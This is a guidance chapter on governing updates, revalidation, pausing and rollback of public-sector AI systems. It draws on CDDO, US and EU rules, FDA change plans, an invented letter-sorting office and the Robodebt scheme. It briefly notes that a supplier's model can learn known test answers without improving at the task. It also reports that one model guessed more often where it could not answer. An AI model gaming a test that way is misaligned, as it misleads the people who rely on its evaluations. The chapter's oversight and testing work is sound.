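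The savings are uncertain too. The department's top official told MPs that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent, so it infers the level from wider statistics. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, puts advances fraud at £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and at £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap too much to establish a fall by themselves. The model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole prevented much more. That may be true, but showing it would require a larger random sample of requests.

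In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Reviewing a request for an advance may not count as investigating a claim, so it is unclear from this answer whether the model is still in use.

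## Controlling updates and repeating validation

The DWP decided to retrain its Universal Credit advances model because it worked poorly for older people. Retraining produces a different model, so error rates measured on the old one may no longer hold. The new model might wrongly refer fewer people in their sixties but make new mistakes about couples. Each time a system changes, the public body has to decide how much of its earlier evidence still applies and which tests to repeat.

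### What can change

The table lists six kinds of change, with examples from the invented office's letter sorter and its assistant, which answers claimants' questions.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt or setting | Staff lower the sorter's threshold or reword the assistant's instructions |
| Retrained model | Developers train the sorter on last year's labelled letters |
| New version | The office releases a redesigned sorter |
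| Supplier's model | The company behind the assistant replaces its language model |
| Document store | An editor updates the guidance from which the assistant draws its answers |
| Context of use | Staff stop reading unmarked letters |

A change that takes seconds to make can have large effects. At the lower threshold the office considered before launch, the sorter would have marked 119 letters a day instead of 57 with the same model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank's analysis of the EU rules, gives a similar hypothetical example in which a personnel department uses the supplier's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the risks to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same.

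Some changes start outside the system. CERRE also imagines a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program then receives scores unlike those its makers tested it on, and may perform worse. In the letter office, a new release of the text-conversion software could affect the sorter in the same way. The office should list every component that feeds the model and treat a change to any of them as a change to the system.

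### Responses by tier

CDDO sets a response to five types of update at each risk tier.

| Update | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or configuration | Peer review and a log entry | Peer review and regression suite | Change advisory board and canary release | As R3, plus a rollback rehearsal and respect for change freezes |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Comparison with the baseline | Repeat of the evaluation tests | Full repeat of validation, with expert review | Independent re-validation and external audit |
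| New version of own model | Version number and change log | Repeat of the evaluation tests and a check of service levels | Canary release with an off switch | "Quarterly re-certification supersedes" |
| Supplier's model | Tell the owner | Regression suite and a check for changes in bias | Pause, re-validate, update the public record | Halt until re-validated and signed off by the senior responsible owner |
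| Document store | Spot check | Comparison of unsupported claims with the baseline | Expert panel and a test of factual accuracy | Experts, independent evaluation and an audit of citations |

A change advisory board reviews proposed changes to live systems. A change freeze is a period when nobody may alter a system, such as the weeks around the April rise in benefit rates.

The text above CDDO's table refers to "all four" triggers, but the table has five rows, and CDDO mentions five triggers elsewhere. The examples in that text leave out the document store, so a content team might wrongly conclude that its edits need no tests. One incorrect benefit rate in the store could give every claimant who asks about it a wrong answer.

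The R4 entry for a new version is also unclear. Taken literally, it could let a critical system skip the canary release that an R3 system needs. CDDO's description of R4 calls for a "rigorous canary", so the entry is best read as requiring both the canary release and the re-certification.

The response to a change depends on its type, not its size. If the assistant were an R3 system, correcting a spelling mistake in its prompt would need board review and a canary release. The office could save work by combining small edits into one monthly release, but finding which edit had caused a fault would then be harder. The table has no row for a change in context, which may need the most thorough tests.

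CDDO also bans silent updates at every tier. The team must record each model change in a register of models and in the decision log, and from R2 upwards also in the service's public transparency record. The practical reason, according to *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, is that a team cannot reproduce a fault or track quality over time without version control.

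An office can only record the changes it knows about, and a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can replace it without telling anyone. The office can check for this by sending the same 50 old letters, with personal details removed, through the sorter every night. The sorter normally gives the same text the same score, so a changed score means something in the system has changed. If a new version changed the scores of 7% of letters, there would be a 97% chance of at least one changed score among the 50 on the first night. If an assistant words its answers differently each time, the office needs a larger test set and has to compare averages.

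### When earlier validation lapses

Only some changes to an AI system invalidate earlier test results, so rules for AI need to specify which ones. For US federal agencies, Vought's memorandum M-25-21 defines a "significant modification" as an update, or a change in the conditions or context of use, that meaningfully alters the AI's impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". Agencies must set out in their impact assessments how they will reassess a high-impact system after such a modification.

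This definition is useful because it covers changes that don't alter the software. If staff stopped reading unmarked letters, the sorter's measured recall would stay the same, but an assessment that described a missed letter as a short delay would become misleading. An agency may not know whether old results are misleading until it has new ones, so it needs a quick test after every update to decide whether a full reassessment is due.

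The EU's AI Act has a narrower test for high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment, even if only its current user continues to use it. A public body that makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

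The Act's preamble is broader than its definition, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system (European Commission, *Recital 128*). CERRE points out that a new assessment need not repeat everything, because under the EU's general guide to product rules a provider can keep its test results for anything the change did not affect.

It is hard to decide whether routine retraining or a supplier's replacement of an underlying language model counts as a substantial change. According to CERRE, this depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated, so a provider can reduce later work by defining that assessment broadly. CERRE wants official guidance with examples and argues that routine updates should generally not count as substantial. Technology companies would benefit from a narrow definition, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members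 that gave support or input to the series. The argument still has some merit, because a provider that needs a new assessment after every repair may leave faults in place.

Suppose a supplier replaces the language model in a tool that assesses benefit claims, and accuracy rises on average. For a US agency, this would probably count as a significant modification, because its test results are for the old model. In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the classification would depend on whether the provider had planned for the replacement. A British department that followed CDDO's table would pause the tool whether or not the replacement had been planned.

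CERRE notes that a canary release, in which a provider sends some live users to an updated system, could legally count in the EU as either research or deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment and the modification is substantial, the provider must complete a new assessment before the release. The EU AI Act also allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, under rules that require a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

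### Plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get approval for certain changes before making them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews a plan for these changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make each planned change without another submission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the plan's three parts. The table lists them, with an example of what the letter office might write for each.

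| Part | Contents | Example in the letter office |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | What will change | Retraining at most once a quarter, on letters labelled by caseworkers |
| Modification protocol | How the team will develop, test and introduce each change | Run both versions on the same 1,000 letters, apply the limits below, then start a canary release |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and safeguards, for each change and for all of them together | Which claimants a worse version would harm, and how staff would notice |

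The office's limits might be that recall stays within 2 points of the launch version's, that no named group's recall falls by more than 5 points, and that the sorter marks no more than 60 letters a day. Each quarter, the team checks that the change is on the list, runs the tests and compares the results with the limits. If the new version passes, the team releases it and records the result. If it fails, or if the change is not on the list, the team must go to the assurance board. Similarly, the FDA requires a new submission from a manufacturer if a change is not in the plan or cannot meet its acceptance criteria, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

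The comparison with the launch version limits cumulative losses. If each update were checked only against the previous version and could lose 2 points of recall, five quarterly updates could all pass while lowering recall from 81% to 71%. CERRE suggests a similar protection for the EU, a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

The FDA expects such a plan to list specific changes whose effects the manufacturer can verify, because a plan that allowed "improvements to accuracy" would permit almost any change. The changes must also stay within the device's intended use. The letter office's plan, for example, could not cover a decision to leave unmarked letters unread, because that would change what the sorter is for. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission, which stops a manufacturer from widening it one step at a time.

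Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised such plans in all three of its main approval routes, though this does not show how well devices perform after the changes. A public body would lack two features of the American arrangement. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer, whereas the letter office's plan would go to its own department's board. A manufacturer also decides when to change its device, but an office that rents a model may not control when the model changes, so its plan can cover the supplier's updates only if the contract requires the supplier to follow it.

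### Comparing two versions on the same letters

A regression suite is a fixed set of test cases that a team reruns after each change to check that what used to work still does. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* gives an example in which a team reruns the suite after each monthly update and 98% of the cases pass. The 2% that fail need individual attention, because there can be a serious new fault even when the pass rate is high.

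The letter office has a suite of 1,000 labelled letters, 500 urgent and 500 not. The old version of the sorter classifies 896 correctly. The new version corrects 40 of the old one's errors and makes 30 new ones, so it classifies 906 correctly, a gain of one percentage point.

The office wants to know whether this gain could be luck. Letters that both versions got right, or both got wrong, cannot show which version is better, so only the 70 others count. If the versions were equally good, each of the 70 would be equally likely to favour either. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

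z = (40 − 30) ÷ √(40 + 30) = 1.20

A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time (p ≈ 0.23), so the gain is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An exact calculation gives about 28%, which leads to the same conclusion.

The margin of error around the gain is about 1.6 points, so the true change is probably between a loss of 0.6 points and a gain of 2.6. If the office had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 letters, the margin would have been about 2.6 points. The office would need about 2,700 letters with the same pattern of errors for a gain of this size to be just statistically significant.

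A non-significant result does not prove that the versions are equally good. But the office may not need the new version to be better if it is cheaper or the supplier is about to withdraw the old one. It can then check whether the test rules out a serious loss. Here the test result makes a loss of more than one point unlikely, which may be enough if no group does much worse.

In this case, the new version does worse for one group. The suite includes 100 urgent letters from people who write in limited English. The old version found 80 of them. The new version finds 3 that the old one missed but misses 18 that the old one found, so recall for this group falls from 80% to 65%. If the versions were equally good for this group, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time. On the other 900 letters, the new version corrects 37 errors and makes 12 new ones, a clear improvement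 that outweighs the group's loss and produces the small average gain.

The office should choose the groups before the test, because each extra comparison adds to the chance of a false alarm, as with drift tests. If a group it didn't choose appears to do worse, the team can test that result on fresh letters before rejecting the version.

If an assistant can answer the same question differently each time, some disagreements between versions are only random variation. The team should first run the old version twice on the same questions. If 50 answers in 1,000 change from right to wrong, or the reverse, between those two runs, then 70 such changes between the old and new versions are only weak evidence that the update had an effect.

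### Better on average, worse in one respect

A more capable model can be worse on a property that a public service depends on. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on a general index of ability. But on questions it could not answer correctly, Carbon guessed instead of declining to answer 11% of the time, compared with 4% for Argon.

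Carbon might still give fewer wrong answers in total, but only if there were about a third as many questions it couldn't answer correctly (4 ÷ 11 = 36%). An office that chose an assistant by the general index could end up giving more claimants false information about their money.

The comparison also depends on effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Carbon's 11% is for its high setting. An office should confirm that Argon ran at a comparable setting before attributing the whole difference to the model. It should then test both models on its own questions at the setting it plans to use, and compare accuracy, unsupported claims and refusals separately. Public rankings cannot replace these tests. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to judge competing models in live use, and the report lists the lack of systematic comparison tools as a gap.

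### Test suites that go out of date

A regression suite goes out of date when the rules change. For example, if Parliament shortens the time that claimants have to send missing forms, the suite will still label some letters about missing forms as routine when they are now urgent. A new version that correctly marks ten of these letters as urgent will appear to have made ten new errors. The policy official who warns the service owner about a new rule should therefore also warn whoever maintains the suite.

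Repeated use also makes a suite less reliable. Suppose developers try 20 equally good versions and choose the one with the highest score. If any two versions differ on about 70 letters in 1,000, luck alone will typically put the winner about one percentage point above the average, which is as large as the gain in the example above. The team should confirm the winner's result on letters that were not used to choose the winner.

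The supplier should not see the test letters either. Vought advises agencies to check that suppliers do not train directly on known test data, since a model can learn the answers to a test without getting better at the task.

The monthly audits of live decisions can supply new cases for the test suite. The office could keep 700 letters in the suite for long-term comparison and replace the other 300 each year, adding urgent letters that the sorter missed in live service. When the rules change, it should correct the old labels and then rerun the current version, because scores from before and after the correction are not comparable.

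### Suppliers' updates, pinning and retirement

When a supplier offers several versions of a model, the office can pin one, so that its software keeps using that version until the office chooses another. Pinning lets the office test a new version while the old one runs the service. Without pinning, claimants affected by a change may discover it before the office does.

Pinning the model does not freeze the rest of the service. The supplier may still change its safety filters or the computers that run the model, and another company may update the text-conversion software. The nightly check of 50 letters is therefore still useful. A pinned model can also miss improvements and security fixes.

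Suppliers eventually withdraw old model versions, since each one costs money to run. When a version is withdrawn, a service that uses it may stop working or move to a successor automatically. The makers of GOV.UK Chat used models from two companies between 2023 and 2026, and teams running long-lived public services should expect to use several models.

CERRE finds that the AI Act barely covers how companies in a supply chain should tell each other about modifications. The original provider must help a company that becomes the new provider of a high-risk system, but this duty may not apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use. A public body therefore has to require notice of modifications in its contract.

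The notice period should depend on how long validation takes. The letter office might need two weeks for the regression suite and group tests, a month at each of the two canary steps, and ten working days for the board's decision. That is about three months. If the new version fails, the office needs roughly three more months to test an alternative, so 30 days' notice is far too short and six months is reasonable.

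Other useful terms would require the supplier to:

- describe what it has changed, including any change to filters or default settings
- keep both versions available during the notice period, so that the office can compare them on current letters
- deliver security fixes separately from changes to the model
- let the office leave without penalty if the new version fails the agreed tests

An agency could base these conditions on Vought's advice to include contract terms that prevent lock-in to one supplier and prioritise performance monitoring. A large supplier may refuse to change its standard contract for one benefits office, but departments that buy together have more influence. An office could also run a model on its own computers, where no supplier can withdraw it, but it would need staff to maintain the model and apply security fixes.

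Before a version disappears, the office should save its marks and scores for the whole regression suite and for a month of recent post, so that it can still compare the old version with later ones on those letters.

### When to repeat validation

A public body can repeat validation at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues asked which was right and what should trigger a new evaluation, and their report lists these as open questions. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* recommends retesting whenever the data, model or processing steps change, and gives quarterly regression tests and annual audits as examples of scheduled checks. Vought requires US agencies to plan both periodic reassessments and reassessments after significant modifications.

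Testing after an event is efficient because the team can concentrate on what the change might have affected. But it depends on someone noticing the event, and some changes come without a release notice. For example, caseworkers may begin to trust the marks too much, or the incoming post may gradually become less like the letters in the test.

Scheduled testing can catch the effects of an update that nobody noticed, but it can be slow. If a silent update lowered recall by ten points at a random time between quarterly checks, the drop would go undetected for six weeks on average, and the sorter would miss about 150 extra urgent letters in that time. Weekly testing would shorten the delay, but staff would spend much of their time labelling letters to test a system that had not changed.

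The letter office could rerun its suite after every update and once a quarter in any case, which costs little because the letters already have labels. Once a year, it could repeat the full validation with fresh letters, group tests and a review of how staff use the marks. It should also bring that full review forward after any of these events:

- a new rule changes which letters are urgent
- another benefit or a new group of claimants joins the service
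- managers cut the team that reads the letters
- an audit finds clearly more missed letters than before

If several annual reviews find nothing, the office might lengthen the interval for the most expensive tests. It should keep the quarterly suite, because a supplier's next update may differ from earlier ones.

### Weighing a pause against security and continuity

When a supplier changes its model, CDDO applies a "presumption to pause until revalidation completes". This general rule appears to cover every tier, although under the table an R1 team only has to tell the owner and an R2 team only has to run tests. A presumption allows exceptions, so a team whose system searches published leaflets could reasonably keep it running during the tests.

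For the letter sorter, a long pause could do more harm than an untested update, just as a delayed launch could. If the sorter were paused for three months of validation, about 2,400 urgent letters that the old version would have found would wait in the ordinary queue. Even a poor new version would move many of them forward. The office would need to limit how many letters it could mark each day, so that a faulty version could not overwhelm the staff, and the staff would need to keep reading all the other letters.

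Pausing is the safer choice for a fraud model that suspends payments, because three months of wrongly flagged claims would harm families more than three months without the model would harm the department. The senior responsible owner should therefore compare the harm from having no system with the harm from a worse one, and record the reasons for any exception.

Pinning avoids much of this conflict because the office can keep running the old version while it tests the new one. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, the office can pay a caseworker to skim the post until the tests are complete. This would take 139 hours a month, which would be expensive but possible for a few weeks. A chatbot that answers thousands of questions a day is harder to replace, so its owners need a second validated model or enough telephone staff.

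Security fixes make the presumption harder to apply. CDDO also lists a publicly recorded security flaw in the software that runs the model as a reason to pause the service. If the supplier's repair counts as a change to the model, the service would stay closed for re-validation even after the flaw was fixed. An office that kept the service open but delayed the repair would leave claimants' data exposed.

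A repair to the surrounding software should not alter the sorter's judgements. The office can test this within minutes by running all 1,000 letters through the repaired system. If every score is unchanged, the team can release the repair the same day and tell the board afterwards. If any score differs, the team should investigate, because the supplier may have included a change to the model. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave unrepaired, the office might still install the repair at once, have caseworkers check a larger sample of letters each day, and finish the full tests within a fixed period. Comparing scores in this way does not suit a language model whose answers vary from run to run, since no two sets of answers will match exactly. Its team could instead prepare a short list of questions on which a wrong answer would do serious harm, run each one several times, and release the repair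 only if every answer is acceptable.

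## Pausing, rolling back and correcting a live system

The invented letter-sorting office has time to run tests before a planned update, but not before a fault in live service. Suppose the supplier of the text-conversion software installs an update one Monday without telling the office, and the software stops reading the backs of double-sided letters. Some claimants mention an eviction or an empty fridge only on the back, so those words no longer reach the sorter, and the number of letters it marks falls from 57 a day to 45.

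### One alarm, from detection to restart

The cumulative sum used to detect falls triggers an alarm on the sixth working day. An analyst checks that the usual amount of post has arrived, then looks at the nightly test of 50 old letters, whose scores haven't changed. The office stores those letters as text, so they skip the text-conversion software. Their unchanged scores therefore suggest that the model is working and the fault lies in an earlier step. The analyst compares 20 scans with their converted text and finds that the backs of the letters are missing from the text.

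Switching off the sorter would make things worse, because the 30 or so urgent letters it still finds each day would return to the ordinary queue, while only about 8 of the 12 missing marks a day belong on urgent letters. The service owner therefore restricts the sorter. It keeps marking letters, but a caseworker also skims the double-sided ones. If three letters in ten are double-sided, the skimming takes two hours a day. With a fraud model that suspends payments, the owner should stop the model and resume the payments before looking for the cause.

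The next day the supplier restores the previous version of its software. The office runs its 1,000 labelled letters through the whole system, starting from the scans, and the scores match the old ones. It then reruns the post from the six faulty days. The sorter marks 72 more letters, about 50 of them urgent. Staff have not read any of them yet, because unmarked letters wait more than ten working days. Caseworkers read all 72 in under four hours. They telephone the people who sent the urgent ones, explain the delay and ask whether it has harmed them.

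Before the office ends the extra skimming, the senior responsible owner should confirm that the team has found the cause, tested the repair on double-sided letters and dealt with the affected post. The team should also replace the 50 stored texts with scans, some double-sided, so that the nightly test covers the step that failed.

The three measures in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* would make this incident look minor:

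- **Override rate** would hardly move, because a missing mark gives staff nothing to remove.
- **Mean time to shutdown** leaves out the six days before anyone knew about the fault.
- **Undo request rate** would be 72 out of about 5,700 letters, or 1.3%. Those 72 included about 17% of the urgent letters that arrived in the six days.

The framework also suggests recording the average time to detect and resolve incidents. The office should record both, and the time between an alarm and a decision, because a quick shutdown is of little use if a manager takes a week to order it.

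CDDO requires that a named person can pause, disable or roll back any AI component, but does not specify who. It makes the service owner accountable for incidents and the on-call staff responsible for handling them. An owner may hesitate to stop their own service, so the office could let anyone on the on-call rota restrict or stop the sorter, and let only the senior responsible owner restart it. A mistaken stop would do little harm if the office reran the day's letters afterwards.

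### When a service has to pause

Apart from its minimum pass marks, CDDO lists triggers for a pause in each of its nine risk categories.

| Risk category | Trigger for a pause |
|---|---|
| Financial | Running costs above 1.5 times the business case |
| Legal and regulatory compliance | A privacy or equality assessment finding above "low" that nobody has fixed |
| Transparency and explainability | A missing or outdated public record, from R2 upwards |
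| Fairness | A gap between groups that widens over two monitoring cycles |
| Accountability and governance | A new senior responsible owner without a handover within 10 working days |
| Contestability and redress | More than 5% of redress cases miss the service's agreed standard |
| Technical robustness | A drift alert that lasts more than one cycle without action |
| Security | Any incident of the highest severity, or a publicly recorded flaw in the software that runs the model |
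| People and the environment | A safeguarding incident, or a breach of the sustainability budget |

The missing back pages would probably not have met any of these triggers, unless someone was harmed and the office treated that as a safeguarding incident. The drift trigger applies only if nobody acts, and CDDO does not define "action", so a meeting about the alert might count. CDDO also does not set the length of a cycle. If the office measured fairness quarterly, a gap could widen for six months before the trigger required a pause.

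Other triggers may be too strict. For example, an outdated public record would pause the sorter and send about 800 urgent letters a month back to the ordinary queue. A two-week deadline to correct the record would be more sensible. The redress trigger, by contrast, would probably not apply if the office handled every appeal on time but lost them all. The office should add a trigger for repeated successful appeals on the same ground.

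The team must notify the senior information risk owner, the data protection officer and the AI governance board of the most severe incidents within 24 hours. CDDO does not define severity or set a deadline for telling the people affected. The office could put any fault that may have caused someone serious harm in the top class, and set its own deadline for contacting claimants, perhaps two working days after identifying them.

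### Staff for the fallback

Rollback plans often include "return to manual work", which is possible only if enough people are available. Reading 20,000 letters a month at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time people. The invented office still has those people, so without the sorter the only other person it would need is a caseworker to skim the post for urgent letters.

Suppose managers had instead cut the team to two and told them to read only the marked letters and a sample of the rest. Two people can read about 5,600 letters a month, so if the sorter stopped, 14,400 would go unread every month. If it took three months to recruit and train replacements, the backlog would reach 43,200 letters, more than a year's work for one person in addition to the work of reading new letters. Managers would then be under great pressure to keep a faulty system running.

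The replacements also need to know the work, and *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* asks organisations to assess the risk that staff lose the skills to do it. If a fifth of caseworkers leave each year, after three years about half of the team will never have worked without the sorter. The office could hide the sorter's marks one day a month and have caseworkers skim that day's 950 letters unaided. This would take less than seven hours in total, keep the skill in use and show how many urgent letters staff find on their own.

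In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop for AI agents was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let agents run without a person only with minimal privileges, good risk management and a well-protected network. Those conditions limit what an agent can break into or damage, but they would not reveal that it had wrongly refused someone's claim.

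Rojas is right that human review protects nobody if no one is there to do it. But staff cuts are a reason to automate fewer decisions with serious consequences, because they also remove the people who would take over if the agents failed. A public body that cannot staff the review it promised should limit what the system may do until it has the staff.

### What human oversight can catch

Even with enough reviewers, people tend to defer to automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so even their review was not a reliable safeguard.

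People also overlook what a system fails to point out. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. When a usually reliable aid failed to announce an event, students using it were more likely to miss the event than students working without an aid. A caseworker who opens a letter the system has not marked is in a similar position. Both studies were experiments. Staff who handle real cases may take more care, but they may also have less time.

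Deference is not universal, since staff can also start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. A single override rate cannot show which is happening, because it combines three things:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that staff catch, and w is the share of correct outputs that staff overrule by mistake. Suppose two offices use systems that recommend whether to approve a payment, and staff in both override 2% of the recommendations but never overrule a correct one. In the first office, 2% of recommendations are wrong and staff catch them all. In the second, 20% are wrong and staff catch one in ten, so 18% of the decisions are still wrong after review.

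A low override rate is a good sign only if an independent check finds few errors in the decisions that staff let stand. If the rate suddenly drops from 8% to 2% while the system and its cases stay the same, staff have probably stopped checking. Reviewers need enough time, access to the original evidence and permission to disagree without harming their performance figures, but none of this helps if the rule they apply is wrong.

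### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated calculation that did not use machine learning, applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission described "a system of business rules" that stayed in place until people changed them, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning stresses in *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023) that people made the decisions, which were then applied at scale. The software worked as designed, so a drift alarm would have had nothing to detect.

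According to the Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings people had declared with their employers' reports to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, often a full year. Michigan's fraud system averaged quarterly wages in a similar way. Anyone who had worked for only part of the period could appear to have hidden earnings while on benefits. The law based entitlement on actual earnings in each fortnight.

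People had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

The warnings began before the launch. The table draws on that overview and on the *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023).

| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Lawyers and policy officials at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not comply with the law | Senior officials in both departments; the minister was told that the law would need to change | Officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet |
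| 2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond | Managers at Human Services | They drafted a briefing for the head of the department but did not send it |
| 2016–17 | Compliance officer Colleen Taylor warned that staff could not investigate cases properly | Her supervisor, a help desk, her directors and, in January 2017, the head of the department | The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns |
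| From 2016 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services | It reworked the individual cases and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors' draft advice said that the method was not permissible | Social Services | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government | It announced an end to debts based only on averaging that November |

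Human Services had also seen, in a 2014 analysis of its own figures, that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

The tribunal gave many warnings. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate in 431 cases and accepted averaging in the circumstances in 114. A minister gave the first figure as 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. By either figure, the department lost almost four in five of these cases. Yet The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read an important decision against the scheme. She told the Royal Commission that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per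 person, and two or three people could have searched the decisions for the word "averaging".

### Why the scheme continued

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission found that the focus on savings meant it was "never an option to stop", according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary. Officials feared delivering bad news, and the Human Services minister in 2017 believed that a Cabinet decision bound him. Because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, the department could correct one person's debt without others learning that theirs might be wrong too.

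The department paused the online system in January 2017, after weeks of public criticism. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the department used the pause to fix problems with people's experience of the system. That April, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system was consistent with the law, and the department then resumed it. The Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

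The department also added a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This put a person in the process but didn't change the rule, so the result could be just as wrong. A team should restart a system only after correcting the fault that people complained about. Here, the department would have needed to compare a random sample of averaged debts with payslips before sending another letter.

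CDDO's pause triggers might not have stopped Robodebt either, because none is based on the number of successful appeals. Its minimum standards rule out an unresolved legal challenge with a "material likelihood", but officials who insisted that averaging was lawful could have denied that any challenge met that test. A fixed number would be harder to dispute. For example, after five successful appeals on the same ground, the department could be required to stop using the rule until an independent lawyer had reviewed it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended systems for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

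Stopping the online system permanently in January 2017 would have spared many people, perhaps as many as 330,000. By 27 January it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, and the eventual total was about 433,000, according to the Senate report *Accountability and justice*. The number spared would probably have been lower than 330,000 because the 99,404 figure leaves out debts from the earlier manual version. Some people with alleged debts died by suicide. Their deaths may have led to reviews of individual cases, but not of the whole scheme.

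### Correcting past decisions

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. These amounts probably overlap, since the Senate report's estimate of A$1.73 billion for all the debts appears to include the money people had repaid. A first settlement of the victims' class action paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved a second in June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists its terms as A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

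The Independent puts total redress for Robodebt at about A$2.4 billion, including cancelled debts that people had never paid. The refunds, settlements and costs come to about A$1.4 billion in cash, just over half of which was people's own money being returned. By 2023, before the second settlement, the scheme had cost the government A$565.2 million instead of raising A$1.7 billion, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*.

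Redress also takes a long time. The administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. For people who chose an individual assessment, they expect payments to begin in mid-2028, more than 11 years after the first public outcry. Only people who registered by 15 May 2026 can receive anything from the second settlement. Robodebt's original letters had often gone to old addresses, and notices about compensation may have missed some of the same people.

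If a public body records which version of a system, and which rule, affected each case, it can identify everyone affected when it finds a fault, including people who never complained, and correct their cases without asking them to apply. It should stop collecting money at once. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this. After a fault that affects many people, the same protection should cover those who have not yet disputed anything, since they may not know they have a reason to.

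## Evidence records, independent review and compliance

The Australian department that ran Robodebt held hundreds of tribunal decisions against its averaging rule, but the manager of its appeals branch said her staff could not read them all. Evidence about a live service is useful only if people can find and understand it later, including people who did not help collect it.

### Records that outlast the project team

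CDDO requires every AI service to keep its evidence in one place that others can find, "not in one person's head". The table lists four records that the invented letter-sorting office could keep.

| Record | Contents | Use in the letter office |
|---|---|---|
| Model registry | Versions, origin, owner, risk tier, link to the public record, exit plan | Find which version sorted a letter in March |
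| Decision log | Each checkpoint decision, with its date, reasons and conditions | Find who approved that version, and on what evidence |
| Public transparency record | Purpose, data, human involvement and known risks, in plain language | Let claimants and campaigners learn that the sorter exists |
| Assurance case | The argument that links a claim about the sorter to the evidence | Check whether the reasons for running it still hold |

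The records need common reference numbers. Suppose a claimant complains that her letter about an eviction went unread for two weeks. An analyst can use the letter's number to find the score it received and the version of the sorter that scored it, then look up that version's tests in the registry and its approval in the decision log. If the registry lists "version 4" but the decision log refers to "the spring release", the analyst may never connect them.

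Staff should correct a record by adding a new entry and keeping the old one. When the senior responsible owner limited the sorter to typed letters, the log should have recorded the reason (none of the 800 test letters was handwritten) and the date of the next review. A later manager who saw only "approved" might use the sorter for all letters.

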